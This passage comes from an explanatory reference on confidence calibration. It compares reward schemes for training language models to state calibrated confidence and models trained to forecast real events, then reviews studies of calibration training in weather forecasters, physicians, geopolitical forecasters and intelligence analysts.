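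Ma and colleagues' calibration reward uses the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target that mixes its success rate on the question with the result of the particular answer. Tan and colleagues note that this is not a proper scoring rule. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, an equal mixture gives targets of 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. The model then minimizes the average difference by always stating 80%. If the difference were squared, the best report would be 60%.

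### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before a model starts to reason, its confidence can only estimate how often it solves questions like this one. Afterwards, its confidence can reflect how the reasoning went and which answer the model reached. Finlay and colleagues argue that these two estimates need different targets. If six of a model's eight attempts at a problem succeed, the target before reasoning is 75% for all eight. The target after reasoning is 100% for each of the six right answers and 0% for each of the two wrong ones.

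CALIBER has the model state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The researchers trained two models on 30,000 mathematics problems. They measured the confidence given after reasoning, except for the method that asks for it only beforehand.

| | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.50 | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.53 |
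| RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.75 | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.81 |
| Before reasoning only | 80.1% | 0.070 | 0.68 | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.51 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.81 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.80 |

The advantage over RLCR is large for the smaller model but nearly disappears for the larger one. Finlay and colleagues also used these test questions to choose which version of each model to keep, so small differences mean little. The 30B model that gave its confidence only before reasoning had learned little more than its average accuracy.

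A better test of the argument is to swap the two targets. On the mathematics problems, swapping did not worsen the 7B model's ECE but raised the 30B model's from 0.022 to 0.087. On all three question sets from other subjects, both models had a lower ECE with the matched targets, so the match seems to matter most outside the training data.

The estimate before reasoning was also hard to train. Its target is the same for all responses to a question, so if the model keeps stating similar values, the rewards barely differ and the model has little to learn from. In early attempts, the estimates collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. Finlay and colleagues had to spend the first 400 of the 7B model's 500 training steps on this estimate alone.

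In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) also ask the model for two numbers, but it gives both its confidence in its answer and its confidence in its reasoning with the finished response. They add a penalty to the RLCR reward that grows with the gap between the two numbers when the answer is right, and with the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The penalty is meant to stop a model from being sure of an answer that rests on poor reasoning.

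On subjects not covered in training, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.16 with this method and 0.20 with RLCR, but AUROC was 0.54 with both. Qwen3-8B's ECE improved from 0.22 to 0.17 and its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69. Accuracy was slightly higher than with RLCR.

Part of the improvement in ECE may come from a confidence shift built into the reward. The reward doesn't grade the reasoning separately, so it scores the model's confidence in both its answer and its reasoning by whether the answer was right. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and the extra penalties have the same weight as the Brier penalty, it maximizes its expected reward by stating 40% confidence in its answer and 20% in its reasoning. The reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and it favors confidence that is too low. This will help a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions and hurt one that isn't.

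### Rewards for several answers at once

RLCR scores each answer separately, so a model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts and be very confident in each. If only one answer can be right, the model's confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues found that after RLCR, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but above 100% on unfamiliar questions.

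Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to give several different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty. Where only one answer can be right, they also require the confidences to add up to no more than 100%. Because the penalty is an average, each answer contributes only a fraction of it, so the model still gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

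They tested this on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, asking for three per case. A model trained with ordinary RLCR and sampled three times gave an average of 0.65 correct diagnoses per case and often repeated itself. The model trained to give three at once averaged 0.77 and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first diagnosis was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model. On programming problems, training the model to give several answers at once considerably increased both the number of correct solutions and the accuracy of the first one.

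The confidences for whole sets of answers were also better calibrated than those of models trained on single answers. A doctor deciding which tests to order may find a list of answers with probabilities more useful than a better first guess.

### Which human difficulties remain

A model trained directly on a scoring rule doesn't need to understand the rule and has no incentive to give a safer report. It also matters less that the differences between scores are small, because so many responses are scored, about 640,000 in Damani and colleagues' main training run.

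When the students in Danz and colleagues' experiment had an incentive to misreport, they could distort only the probability, because they could not change which urn the computer had picked. A language model chooses both its answer and its confidence, so a badly weighted reward can lead it to give a worse answer than it could have and report its confidence in that answer accurately.

Language models also share people's habit of using a few round numbers, and it does more harm in models. A person who has only ever said 90% can read a calibration report and say 65% the next day, but reinforcement learning can make a model say 65% more often only after the model has happened to say it in training.

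The model's calibration also depends on how accurately its answers are marked. If an automatic checker wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, a model that is right 80% of the time will learn to give 72% as its confidence. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers partly because a program can mark those almost perfectly.

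## Practice with frequent outcomes, from weather forecasters to forecasting models

Laboratory training lasts hours or weeks. Some professionals judge probabilities every working day for years and soon learn the outcomes, and a few of these groups are among the best-calibrated people researchers have found.

Weather forecasters are the standard example. The US National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, examined almost 25,000 rain forecasts from Chicago over four years and found that the stated probabilities very closely matched how often it rained. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, report that the meteorologists' next-day rain forecasts had an average Brier score of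 0.13.

Expert bridge players are also well calibrated. The bidding sets a contract, the number of tricks one side must win, and the players find out within minutes whether that side succeeds. Keren (1987), in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, asked players after the bidding how likely the contract was to succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

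Physicians can be far worse calibrated. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) had nine physicians estimate the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough. When they put the chance at nearly 90%, fewer than 20% of the patients had it.

### Why related questions might help

Keren's explanation is that people learn from feedback when the questions are related, because each outcome then informs the next judgment. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecaster can use that outcome the next time a similar front approaches. When the questions are unrelated, the answer to one doesn't help with the next, as when someone learns that absinthe is a liqueur and then has to decide where potatoes come from.

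Outcomes on related questions can teach a forecaster which signs predict rain, as environmental feedback does, and how often an 80% forecast comes true. Niu and Harvey's review of laboratory studies similarly found that outcome feedback tended to reduce bias only when the questions were related.

But answering related questions can't be enough, since the physicians judged the same disease repeatedly. In a 1982 update of their review, Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed to other differences. Weather forecasters have years of practice at stating probabilities, and they soon see a clear outcome. A physician considers many diseases in a day and often never learns the outcome, because the patient doesn't return or sees someone else.

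### Other explanations for good calibration

Part of the difference may come from knowing the base rate, which is how often an event happens overall. Weather forecasters can get the base rate from climate records, and forecasting it every day would make them well calibrated without any skill. The Chicago forecasters did much more, using a wide range of probabilities and staying well calibrated across it.

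Neglecting the base rate could produce an error as large as the physicians'. Suppose 3 in 100 patients with a cough have pneumonia, and a set of symptoms is eight times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the others. The odds of pneumonia for a patient with these symptoms are 24 to 97, or about 20%. A physician who ignored the base rate and started from even odds would arrive at 8 to 1, or about 89%.

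Selection could also explain why the experts were better calibrated than the amateurs. Bridge players who misjudge their chances lose more often and may give up before they become experts. The task is also easier for experts, who can read the cards better, and because of the hard-easy effect, this alone might make amateurs look worse calibrated. Keren's comparison can't separate these explanations from the effect of practice, because nobody assigned the players at random to become experts.

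### The geopolitical tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran tournaments in which university-based research groups competed to forecast world events. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions, which makes it possible to test some of these explanations.

Moore and colleagues analysed three years of the project's data, with 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. One question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. IARPA tried to exclude questions with an obvious answer. People chose which questions to answer, gave a probability for every possible outcome, and could update their forecasts whenever they liked. Each time a question closed, they saw their Brier scores.

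On average, people were 65.4% confident in the outcome they considered most likely, and were right 63.3% of the time. They were overconfident by 2.1 points, although the paper's summary gives the figure as 3%. Moore and colleagues contrast this overconfidence with an estimate of 9% from a review of earlier research. People were well calibrated except when they were completely certain. Forecasts made with complete certainty were 7.8% of the total, and only 84% came true, compared with 90% of the forecasts made with 95% confidence.

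The study varied whether people received training and whether they worked alone or in teams. The training was a one-hour online course on probability, taken before making any forecasts, that warned people about overconfidence and included a quiz with feedback on their confidence. The teams had about 15 members, who shared information and criticised each other's reasoning online.

| | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
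|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training lowered confidence by about 1.5 points and raised accuracy by a little under 1 point, so roughly two thirds of its effect on overconfidence came from lower confidence. The benefit lasted through the forecasting year. Working in teams mainly improved accuracy. Training reduced overconfidence by a statistically significant amount among people working alone, but not within teams. Untrained teams and untrained individuals did not differ significantly in overconfidence.

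Random assignment means that teamwork and selection can't explain the effect of training on people who worked alone. The effect of teams is harder to interpret because team members also received advice on working together, shared what they found and could read each other's forecasts. Selection may well explain much of the good calibration overall. The volunteers were interested enough to spend hours a week on the task, 26% of them had doctorates, and they could skip questions they had nothing to contribute to.

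### Did practice improve the forecasts?

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four of the project's tournaments. The training never took more than an hour. It taught people to start with a base rate from similar past events, average independent estimates, update in proportion to new evidence and watch for common biases. In later years, it also covered political reasoning.

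The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than the untrained forecasters' in every year. In the second year, the average was 0.34 with training and 0.39 without it. These scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so on a yes-or-no question they are twice what the formula used elsewhere in this reference would give.

It isn't clear which part of the training worked. In the first year, a different course on imagining scenarios and questioning assumptions improved scores by 11%, about as much as the course on probability. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used, and forecasts that relied on base rates from similar events were the most accurate. But forecasters may have used base rates most often on questions that had good ones, and those questions may have been easier.

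Experience alone did not improve the forecasts. In the second year, untrained returning forecasters averaged 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year, the returning forecasters averaged 0.36 and the newcomers 0.33. Moore and colleagues likewise found that people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one. The comparison may understate the value of experience, because the project moved its most accurate forecasters, known as superforecasters, into separate teams.

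People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, which Chang and colleagues interpret as a benefit of focused practice. But each person decided how often to update. Frequent updating also improves the score directly, because the score averages over every day a question is open and updated forecasts can use more recent news.

These results fit Keren's explanation fairly well. The questions ranged from papal elections to nuclear tests and stayed open for an average of 114 days, so forecasters usually learned an outcome long after making the forecast, and it had little bearing on their next judgment. Extra years of practice shouldn't help much under these conditions. But the tournaments also show that people can be well calibrated without long practice, since confidence was 59% and accuracy was 57% in the first month.

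### Training models on real events

Forecasting questions are useful for training language models because each one eventually has a clear outcome. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract therefore serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. For each question, the researchers chose a random date while trading was open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model output a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score.

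RLCR needs a separate reward for correctness to stop a model from giving deliberately wrong answers. A yes-or-no forecast doesn't have this problem, because the model reports only a probability and can't change the event. It can return when the model has to name the outcome itself. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on open-ended questions generated from the news and rewarded accuracy as well as the Brier score.

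Two projects that trained forecasting models used yes-or-no questions. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a program to write 5,120 questions from news articles and trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a logarithmic score. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for its own evidence before forecasting.

| | Training questions | ECE | Brier score |
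|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | 0.089 → 0.062 | 0.215 → 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 5,120 generated | 0.218 → 0.104 | 0.247 → 0.179 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | 0.185 → 0.128 | 0.254 after training |

The rows use different test questions, so they show how much each model improved rather than which model is best. In the first row, the trained model's results combine seven forecasts per question. This probably isn't the main reason for the gain. When *Future-as-Label* combined forecasts from an untrained model on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score improved only from 0.247 to 0.239 and ECE got slightly worse.

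Human crowds still did better where the researchers compared them with models. On the 1,265 test questions in the 2025 study, Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151 and an ECE of 0.043, both better than the trained model's. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202 and 0.093 on the same measures, so training had put the small model ahead of o1 mainly on calibration.

Afifi and colleagues report that their trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, and three other leading models did worse. A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all five models, and the crowd scored 0.189. The trained model had the lowest ECE of the group. Like the doctor with the newborns, it had become less overconfident without becoming informative.

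### Several lessons from one event

A question that stays open for months can supply more than one training example. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast 1,028 events on several dates each, which made 3,965 forecasting tasks. On each date, the model searched the news available by then and gave a probability for every option. The researchers used the eventual outcome to compute a reward for each forecast.

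The model's Brier score, summed over all the options, fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the option it rated most likely was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Training on only one date per event gave a score of 0.668. Extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome. The best version still performed worse than the crowd.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the model had improved at finding evidence or at judging it. They saved the articles the model found before and after training, then gave both sets to several models that could not search. The articles found after training improved those models' scores by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better, so most of the gain came from better judgment.

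Over half of that gain remained when the models saw only the question, without any articles. The trained model must therefore have learned better starting probabilities, perhaps including a better sense of base rates, as well as how to weigh evidence. The tournament training taught people similar things. The result also suggests that unrelated questions can teach a model more than Keren's account would lead us to expect in a person, perhaps because thousands of varied events share some general patterns.

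### A proper score can still produce overconfidence

Rewarding a model with a proper scoring rule does not guarantee calibrated probabilities, because the training algorithm may distort the reward. For example, the standard version of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, divides differences in reward between responses to the same question by the standard deviation of those responses' rewards.

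Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 99%. If the event happens, the 99% forecast has the better Brier score, by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast is better, by 0.17. The rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, so the 90% forecast has the better score on average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores makes the difference equally large in both cases. Because the 99% forecast scores better nine times out of ten, training then pushes the model towards exaggeration.

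In the 2025 study, 39% of the forecasts from a model trained in the standard way were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 8%. Ye and colleagues confirmed the effect in a controlled comparison, where the division made the model's probabilities too extreme and worsened its calibration. It had no significant effect on how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

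### Slow outcomes and leaked answers

Weather forecasters know within a day whether it rained, but a question about next year's election takes a year to settle. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on questions that are still open and rewards it once the outcomes are known. This makes cheating difficult, but outcomes arrive only as fast as events happen.

Another way to avoid waiting for outcomes is to reward the quality of the research instead. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), a second language model assigns rewards using a rubric. The reward is immediate, but forecasting that the second model scores highly may not produce accurate probabilities.

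Most researchers use past events as a substitute. They show the model only what was known on an earlier date and have it forecast an event whose outcome they already know. A medical student can practise the same way on old case files with the diagnosis covered up. The method provides thousands of outcomes at once, but it works only if the model has no access to the answers.

Answers can leak in several ways:

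- **The model's memory.** If an event happened before the end of the pretraining data, the model may simply remember it. Researchers therefore use events from after that date.
- **Search results.** A web page may have the wrong date, or someone may have updated it after the event. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, remove text from after the forecast date, and have another model check every remaining result.
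- **The choice of questions.** Suppose a question asks whether something will happen by the end of the year, and a researcher collects settled questions in June. Those already settled will mostly be ones where it happened. The 2025 study avoided this by testing only on questions whose original closing date had passed.
- **Repeated training.** A model that sees the same question twice can learn the answer from the first reward. In the 2025 study, the model therefore went through the questions only once, in order of date.

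Strict filters also remove legitimate evidence. In one of Afifi and colleagues' example runs, the model had to judge in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected the pages the model tried to open, and the model ended up reasoning about Trump's position in the 2024 election campaign. This loss of evidence may partly explain why none of the models in that study did better than always predicting 50%.

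Outcome-based rewards also have a weakness that leak filters can't fix. Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a reward based on one outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely justifies what happened. When an unlikely event happens, the reward favours whichever response gave it the highest probability, even if the reasoning in that response was bad. This effect averages out only over many events. Events from the same few months may also share causes, such as a war or a financial crisis, so thousands of questions about them can provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

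### The best models on live benchmarks

Live benchmarks avoid most leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. One of them, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. Its later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models after an extensive search for evidence.

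The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to adjust statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

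Half of the benchmark's questions come from forecasting platforms, and entrants can see a recent market price or crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than this price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. On an index where always saying 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own test models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. A good result on these questions may therefore depend heavily on the crowd's forecasts.

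Metaculus offers a more direct comparison, because its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in summer 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August a bot was in first place in the separate Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

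These rankings use overall scores, which combine calibration with discrimination, so an AI system can match the superforecasters' score without being equally well calibrated. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots combine several forecasts, correct the combined forecast's calibration and cap extreme probabilities. Their makers evidently don't rely on the probabilities the underlying models give.

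## How far calibration training transfers in people

People usually practise calibration on one kind of question and need it for others. An analyst who trains on trivia may then have to forecast next month's news, which could be much harder or easier. Whether the training improves those forecasts depends on what the analyst learned from it.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe a confidence judgment as a two-step process in which people first feel some doubt about an answer and then turn that feeling into a number. People tend to be right more often when they state higher confidence, so the feeling must carry some information about correctness. Koriat and colleagues therefore suggest that miscalibration may come mainly from the second step, and that training might correct it.

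Learning to say 75% instead of 90% would work on any subject where answers that feel equally certain are right as often as they were in training. But answers that feel nearly certain are usually right less often on a hard test than on an easy one, so a correction that fits one test can be wrong for another.

### The hard-easy effect

On two-choice questions, people tend to be overconfident if they get fewer than about 75% to 80% right, and underconfident if they get more. Their confidence is higher on easy tests than on hard ones, but the difference is too small. The sensitivity ratio compares this difference with the difference in accuracy:

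sensitivity ratio = (mean confidence on easy questions − mean confidence on hard questions) / (share correct on easy questions − share correct on hard questions)

Suppose someone gets 90% right on an easy test with a mean confidence of 80%, and 60% right on a hard test with a mean confidence of 70%. Their confidence differs by 10 points and their accuracy by 30, so the ratio is 10/30, or 0.33, compared with an ideal of 1.

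If training lowers this person's confidence by 10 points on every question, they are no longer overconfident on the hard test, but their underconfidence on the easy test doubles to 20 points. The ratio is still 0.33. A person who has learned only to shift their confidence can be well calibrated at one level of difficulty and badly calibrated at others.

### How much of the effect is statistical

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that the hard-easy effect can appear without any flaw in people's thinking. One cause is that the confidence scale has limits, at 50% and 100% on two-choice questions. If people's stated numbers vary at random around what they believe, someone who is certain can only miss by going too low, and someone who is guessing can only miss by going too high. Confidence is then too low on easy tests and too high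 on hard ones.

Luck is another cause, because researchers use accuracy both to decide which tests were easy and to calculate overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy. Suppose someone takes four equally difficult tests, knows enough to get 75% right on average, and always reports 75% confidence. By luck, they score 80% on two tests and 70% on the other two. They then appear underconfident by 5 points on the two "easy" tests and overconfident by 5 points on the two "hard" ones.

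Regression towards the mean adds to both overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones. Confidence and accuracy are only loosely correlated, so tests with unusually low or high accuracy tend to have confidence closer to the average. Some of this is measurement error. Juslin and colleagues accept that some of it may be real and repeatable, but doubt that it reflects a bias in how people process information.

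Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, shows how hard the effect is to avoid. Let d be the share correct on a test and f the mean confidence. Overconfidence is f − d, and its covariance with accuracy across many tests is:

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

The hard-easy effect is a negative value, and even a judge who gives every question exactly the right probability would show it. Across many tests drawn from the same pool of questions, luck makes that judge's score vary more than their mean confidence. On a test where confidence is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, random error in stated confidence could reverse the sign only if the error's variance were above 0.167, and estimates from real data are between 0.015 and 0.03. Since perfect judges show the effect, and so do people who answer without reading the questions, Merkle concludes that the effect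 can't show how good a judge is.

The size of the effect can still be informative. Merkle's tests differ in difficulty only by chance, whereas an experimenter can choose questions that differ a great deal. Juslin and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the effect remains after correction, using 17 data sets from their own laboratory. Before any correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy, equivalent to a sensitivity ratio of 0.37. Correcting for the ends of the scale reduced the 0.63 to 0.41, and correcting for luck instead reduced it to 0.42. With both corrections it was 0.20, which they could not distinguish from zero. They warn that errors may accumulate when corrections are combined.

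Juslin and colleagues also found that much of people's overconfidence depends on how the questions are chosen. In studies that sampled questions at random from a natural set, such as all the countries in the world, people were 73% confident on average and got 72% right. In the other studies, most of which used hand-picked questions, confidence was also 73% but accuracy was only 64%. Griffin and Tversky had argued that people seemed better calibrated on random samples only because those questions were easier. When Juslin and colleagues compared equally hard tests, on which people got about 65% right, overconfidence was 5 points with random samples and 10 points with the others. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the gap. People who train on hand-picked questions may learn to doubt themselves more than ordinary questions warrant.

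### Testing the experts

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff directly measured sensitivity to difficulty in eight probability experts. The experts were the two researchers, two of their assistants and four other psychologists who had studied probability judgments. The researchers compared them with 15 people from their earlier training experiments and 12 people without training.

Every participant answered 500 two-choice questions about which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two historical events came first. Each question involved two numbers, such as two populations. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff classed the 250 questions with the largest ratios between the numbers as easy in advance, and the rest as hard. Participants got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones.

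| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68.4% | 67.7% | 75.0% |
| Mean confidence | 74.1% | 64.8% | 68.2% |
| Overconfidence | +0.057 | −0.029 | −0.068 |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity ratio | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had about half the calibration error of the untrained group and the experts. Its training had ended between three months and a year earlier, so the effect seems to have lasted. The untrained group claimed certainty on 22% of its answers and was wrong on 15% of those, while the trained group claimed certainty on 10% and was wrong on 4% of those. But the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and they asked only the trained people and the experts to be as well calibrated as possible. Also, only 16 of the 24 people from the training experiments agreed to return.

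Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also suspected that the trained group had been lucky with the test. From each group's results on the easy and hard questions, they estimated the accuracy at which it would be neither overconfident nor underconfident. This was 78% for the untrained group, 63% for the trained group and 58% for the experts. The trained group got 68% right on this test, close to its 67% in the last round of training, so the difficulty suited it. Going by the same figures, if both groups had got 80% right on an easier test, the trained group would have been underconfident by about 12 points and the untrained group by only one or two.

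The trained group's sensitivity ratio was no better than the untrained group's, as we would expect if training had only lowered everyone's confidence.

All eight experts were underconfident. In an early study, similar staff at an institute in the same field, who knew nothing about calibration at the time, had been severely overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the experts were so determined to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected. Reading the research apparently taught them to shift their confidence too.

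However, the experts were clearly more sensitive to difficulty, and the statistical explanations do not imply that the groups should differ. Luck matters little with 250 questions in each half. Juslin and colleagues estimate that random error at the ends of the scale would lower the ratio only to about 0.78, well above any group's ratio.

The rest of the shortfall may come from missing knowledge rather than poor self-monitoring. Suppose someone answers 200 questions about which of two cities is larger, gives 70% confidence each time, and gets 140 right, which is perfect calibration. In half the pairs, one city is far larger than the other, and the person gets 80 right. In the other half, the cities are close in size, and the person gets 60 right. Scored separately, the person appears underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones, and could avoid this only by knowing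 more about the populations. The experts did know more, getting 75% right, and this may explain part of their higher ratio.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff similarly doubted whether people could do much better. To most people, a hard question is one they feel unsure about. To adjust for difficulty, they would have to notice that a question seems hard even though they feel sure of the answer, and then lower their confidence. Both researchers had above-average ratios even among the experts, but they had not consciously adjusted for difficulty and didn't know how they had done so well.

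### Analysts with two opposite errors

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The online course takes three to four hours and includes six practice tests, after which people see the right answers and how their confidence compared with their accuracy. It also teaches people to check their confidence by imagining a choice between two bets. One pays $1,000 if their answer is right, and the other pays $1,000 on the spin of a wheel, with a chance of winning equal to their stated confidence. If they prefer the wheel, they should lower their confidence.

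The analysts took a two-part test about a week before the course and usually a day or so after it. They judged 20 statements about which of two cities had more people and gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities. The course used both kinds of question but covered many other subjects.

The analysts were overconfident on one task and underconfident on the other. Averaged over both occasions, their 90% ranges contained the true population only 56% of the time, while on the two-choice questions they were underconfident by 12 points. After the course, they were much less overconfident about their ranges but more underconfident on the two-choice questions. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had lowered the analysts' confidence without improving their self-monitoring. The researchers had not expected opposite errors, and using only one task would have led them to a misleading conclusion.

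The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the course from other changes between the tests. The second test used new questions, which Kelly and Mandel had matched for difficulty using an earlier sample, but the analysts' accuracy on the two-choice questions fell from 80% before the course to 76% after it. This drop can't explain why underconfidence grew, because lower accuracy alone would have reduced it. Mean confidence must have fallen by more than 4 percentage points. Practice is also an unlikely cause, since people who practised without feedback in Niu and Harvey's experiment became more confident.

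Gains on the two tasks were uncorrelated (r = −0.06 for the size of the error, ignoring its direction). Kelly and Mandel argue that better self-monitoring should have helped the same people on both tasks. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the growth in underconfidence, because 20 questions give only a very rough measure of one person's calibration. At the analysts' level of accuracy, luck alone would typically change a person's two-choice score by about 13 points from one test to the next, which could hide a real correlation. A general habit of lowering confidence should also have affected the same people on both tasks, but the changes in overconfidence were uncorrelated too (r = −0.10).

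The content of the course may have caused the shift. The course discussed overconfidence far more than underconfidence, told people they were probably overconfident, and advised them to start with extremely wide ranges. It also included a premortem, in which people assume their answer is wrong and explain why. Training that warned equally against both errors might work better. The analysts may also have been unusual, because earlier research had found Canadian intelligence forecasts to be underconfident.

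### Signs of better self-monitoring

If training improved self-monitoring, people's confidence should fall where it was too high and rise where it was too low, and their sensitivity ratio should move towards 1. Their AUROC, which a confidence shift leaves unchanged, should also rise without a gain in accuracy that could explain it. Less overconfidence on a new task is not enough to show better self-monitoring, because a confidence shift would also reduce overconfidence whenever people start out overconfident.

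Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, found a clear case of transfer that a shift in confidence explains. They showed 96 students a short film clip and then asked them 50 general-knowledge questions. Two days later, the students answered 50 eyewitness-style questions about the clip. Just before the second test, one group read that they had been overconfident on the first, another read that most people are overconfident, and a third read neither.

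The students who read either message were 56% confident on average, compared with 69% for the others, and their overconfidence was 6 points instead of 17. Confidence did not differ significantly between the two messages, so a general remark about other people may have been nearly as effective as personal feedback. The messages did not affect accuracy or discrimination. They also had no detectable effect on the calibration score, but the study could easily have missed one, because that fall in overconfidence would improve the score by only about 0.025, and the standard deviation between students was 0.08.

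Gruetzemacher and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. The more challenging version of their app's generic training modestly improved football forecasts on overconfidence, calibration and the Brier score. But all three measures can improve when overconfident people lower their confidence, even if they get no better at telling which forecasts will be right. The analysis compared students with similar measured characteristics, but they may have differed in other ways. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

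Adams and Adams instead trained people on several tasks. Their 1961 paper, *Realism of confidence judgments*, describes a way to measure how well confidence matches performance in perception, movement, memory and other tasks. According to *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019), Adams and Adams found moderate transfer in 1958. In 1961 they reported that training on a series of tasks also improved calibration on a separate task, though by less than on the practised tasks.

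If people were overconfident on every task, they could also produce this result by lowering their confidence by the same amount on all of them. Practising several tasks would provide better evidence if people began overconfident on some and underconfident on others, because no single shift could correct both errors. Variety may still help people learn, since research on analogies suggests that people recognise a common principle more easily after seeing it in several problems.

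Babadimas and colleagues tested transfer with 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates. They gave the participants general-knowledge questions to answer with 80% ranges. Next, 25 participants received a report on their calibration, with advice to give wider ranges, and the other 29 did not. Everyone then answered more general-knowledge questions and a set about petroleum engineering.

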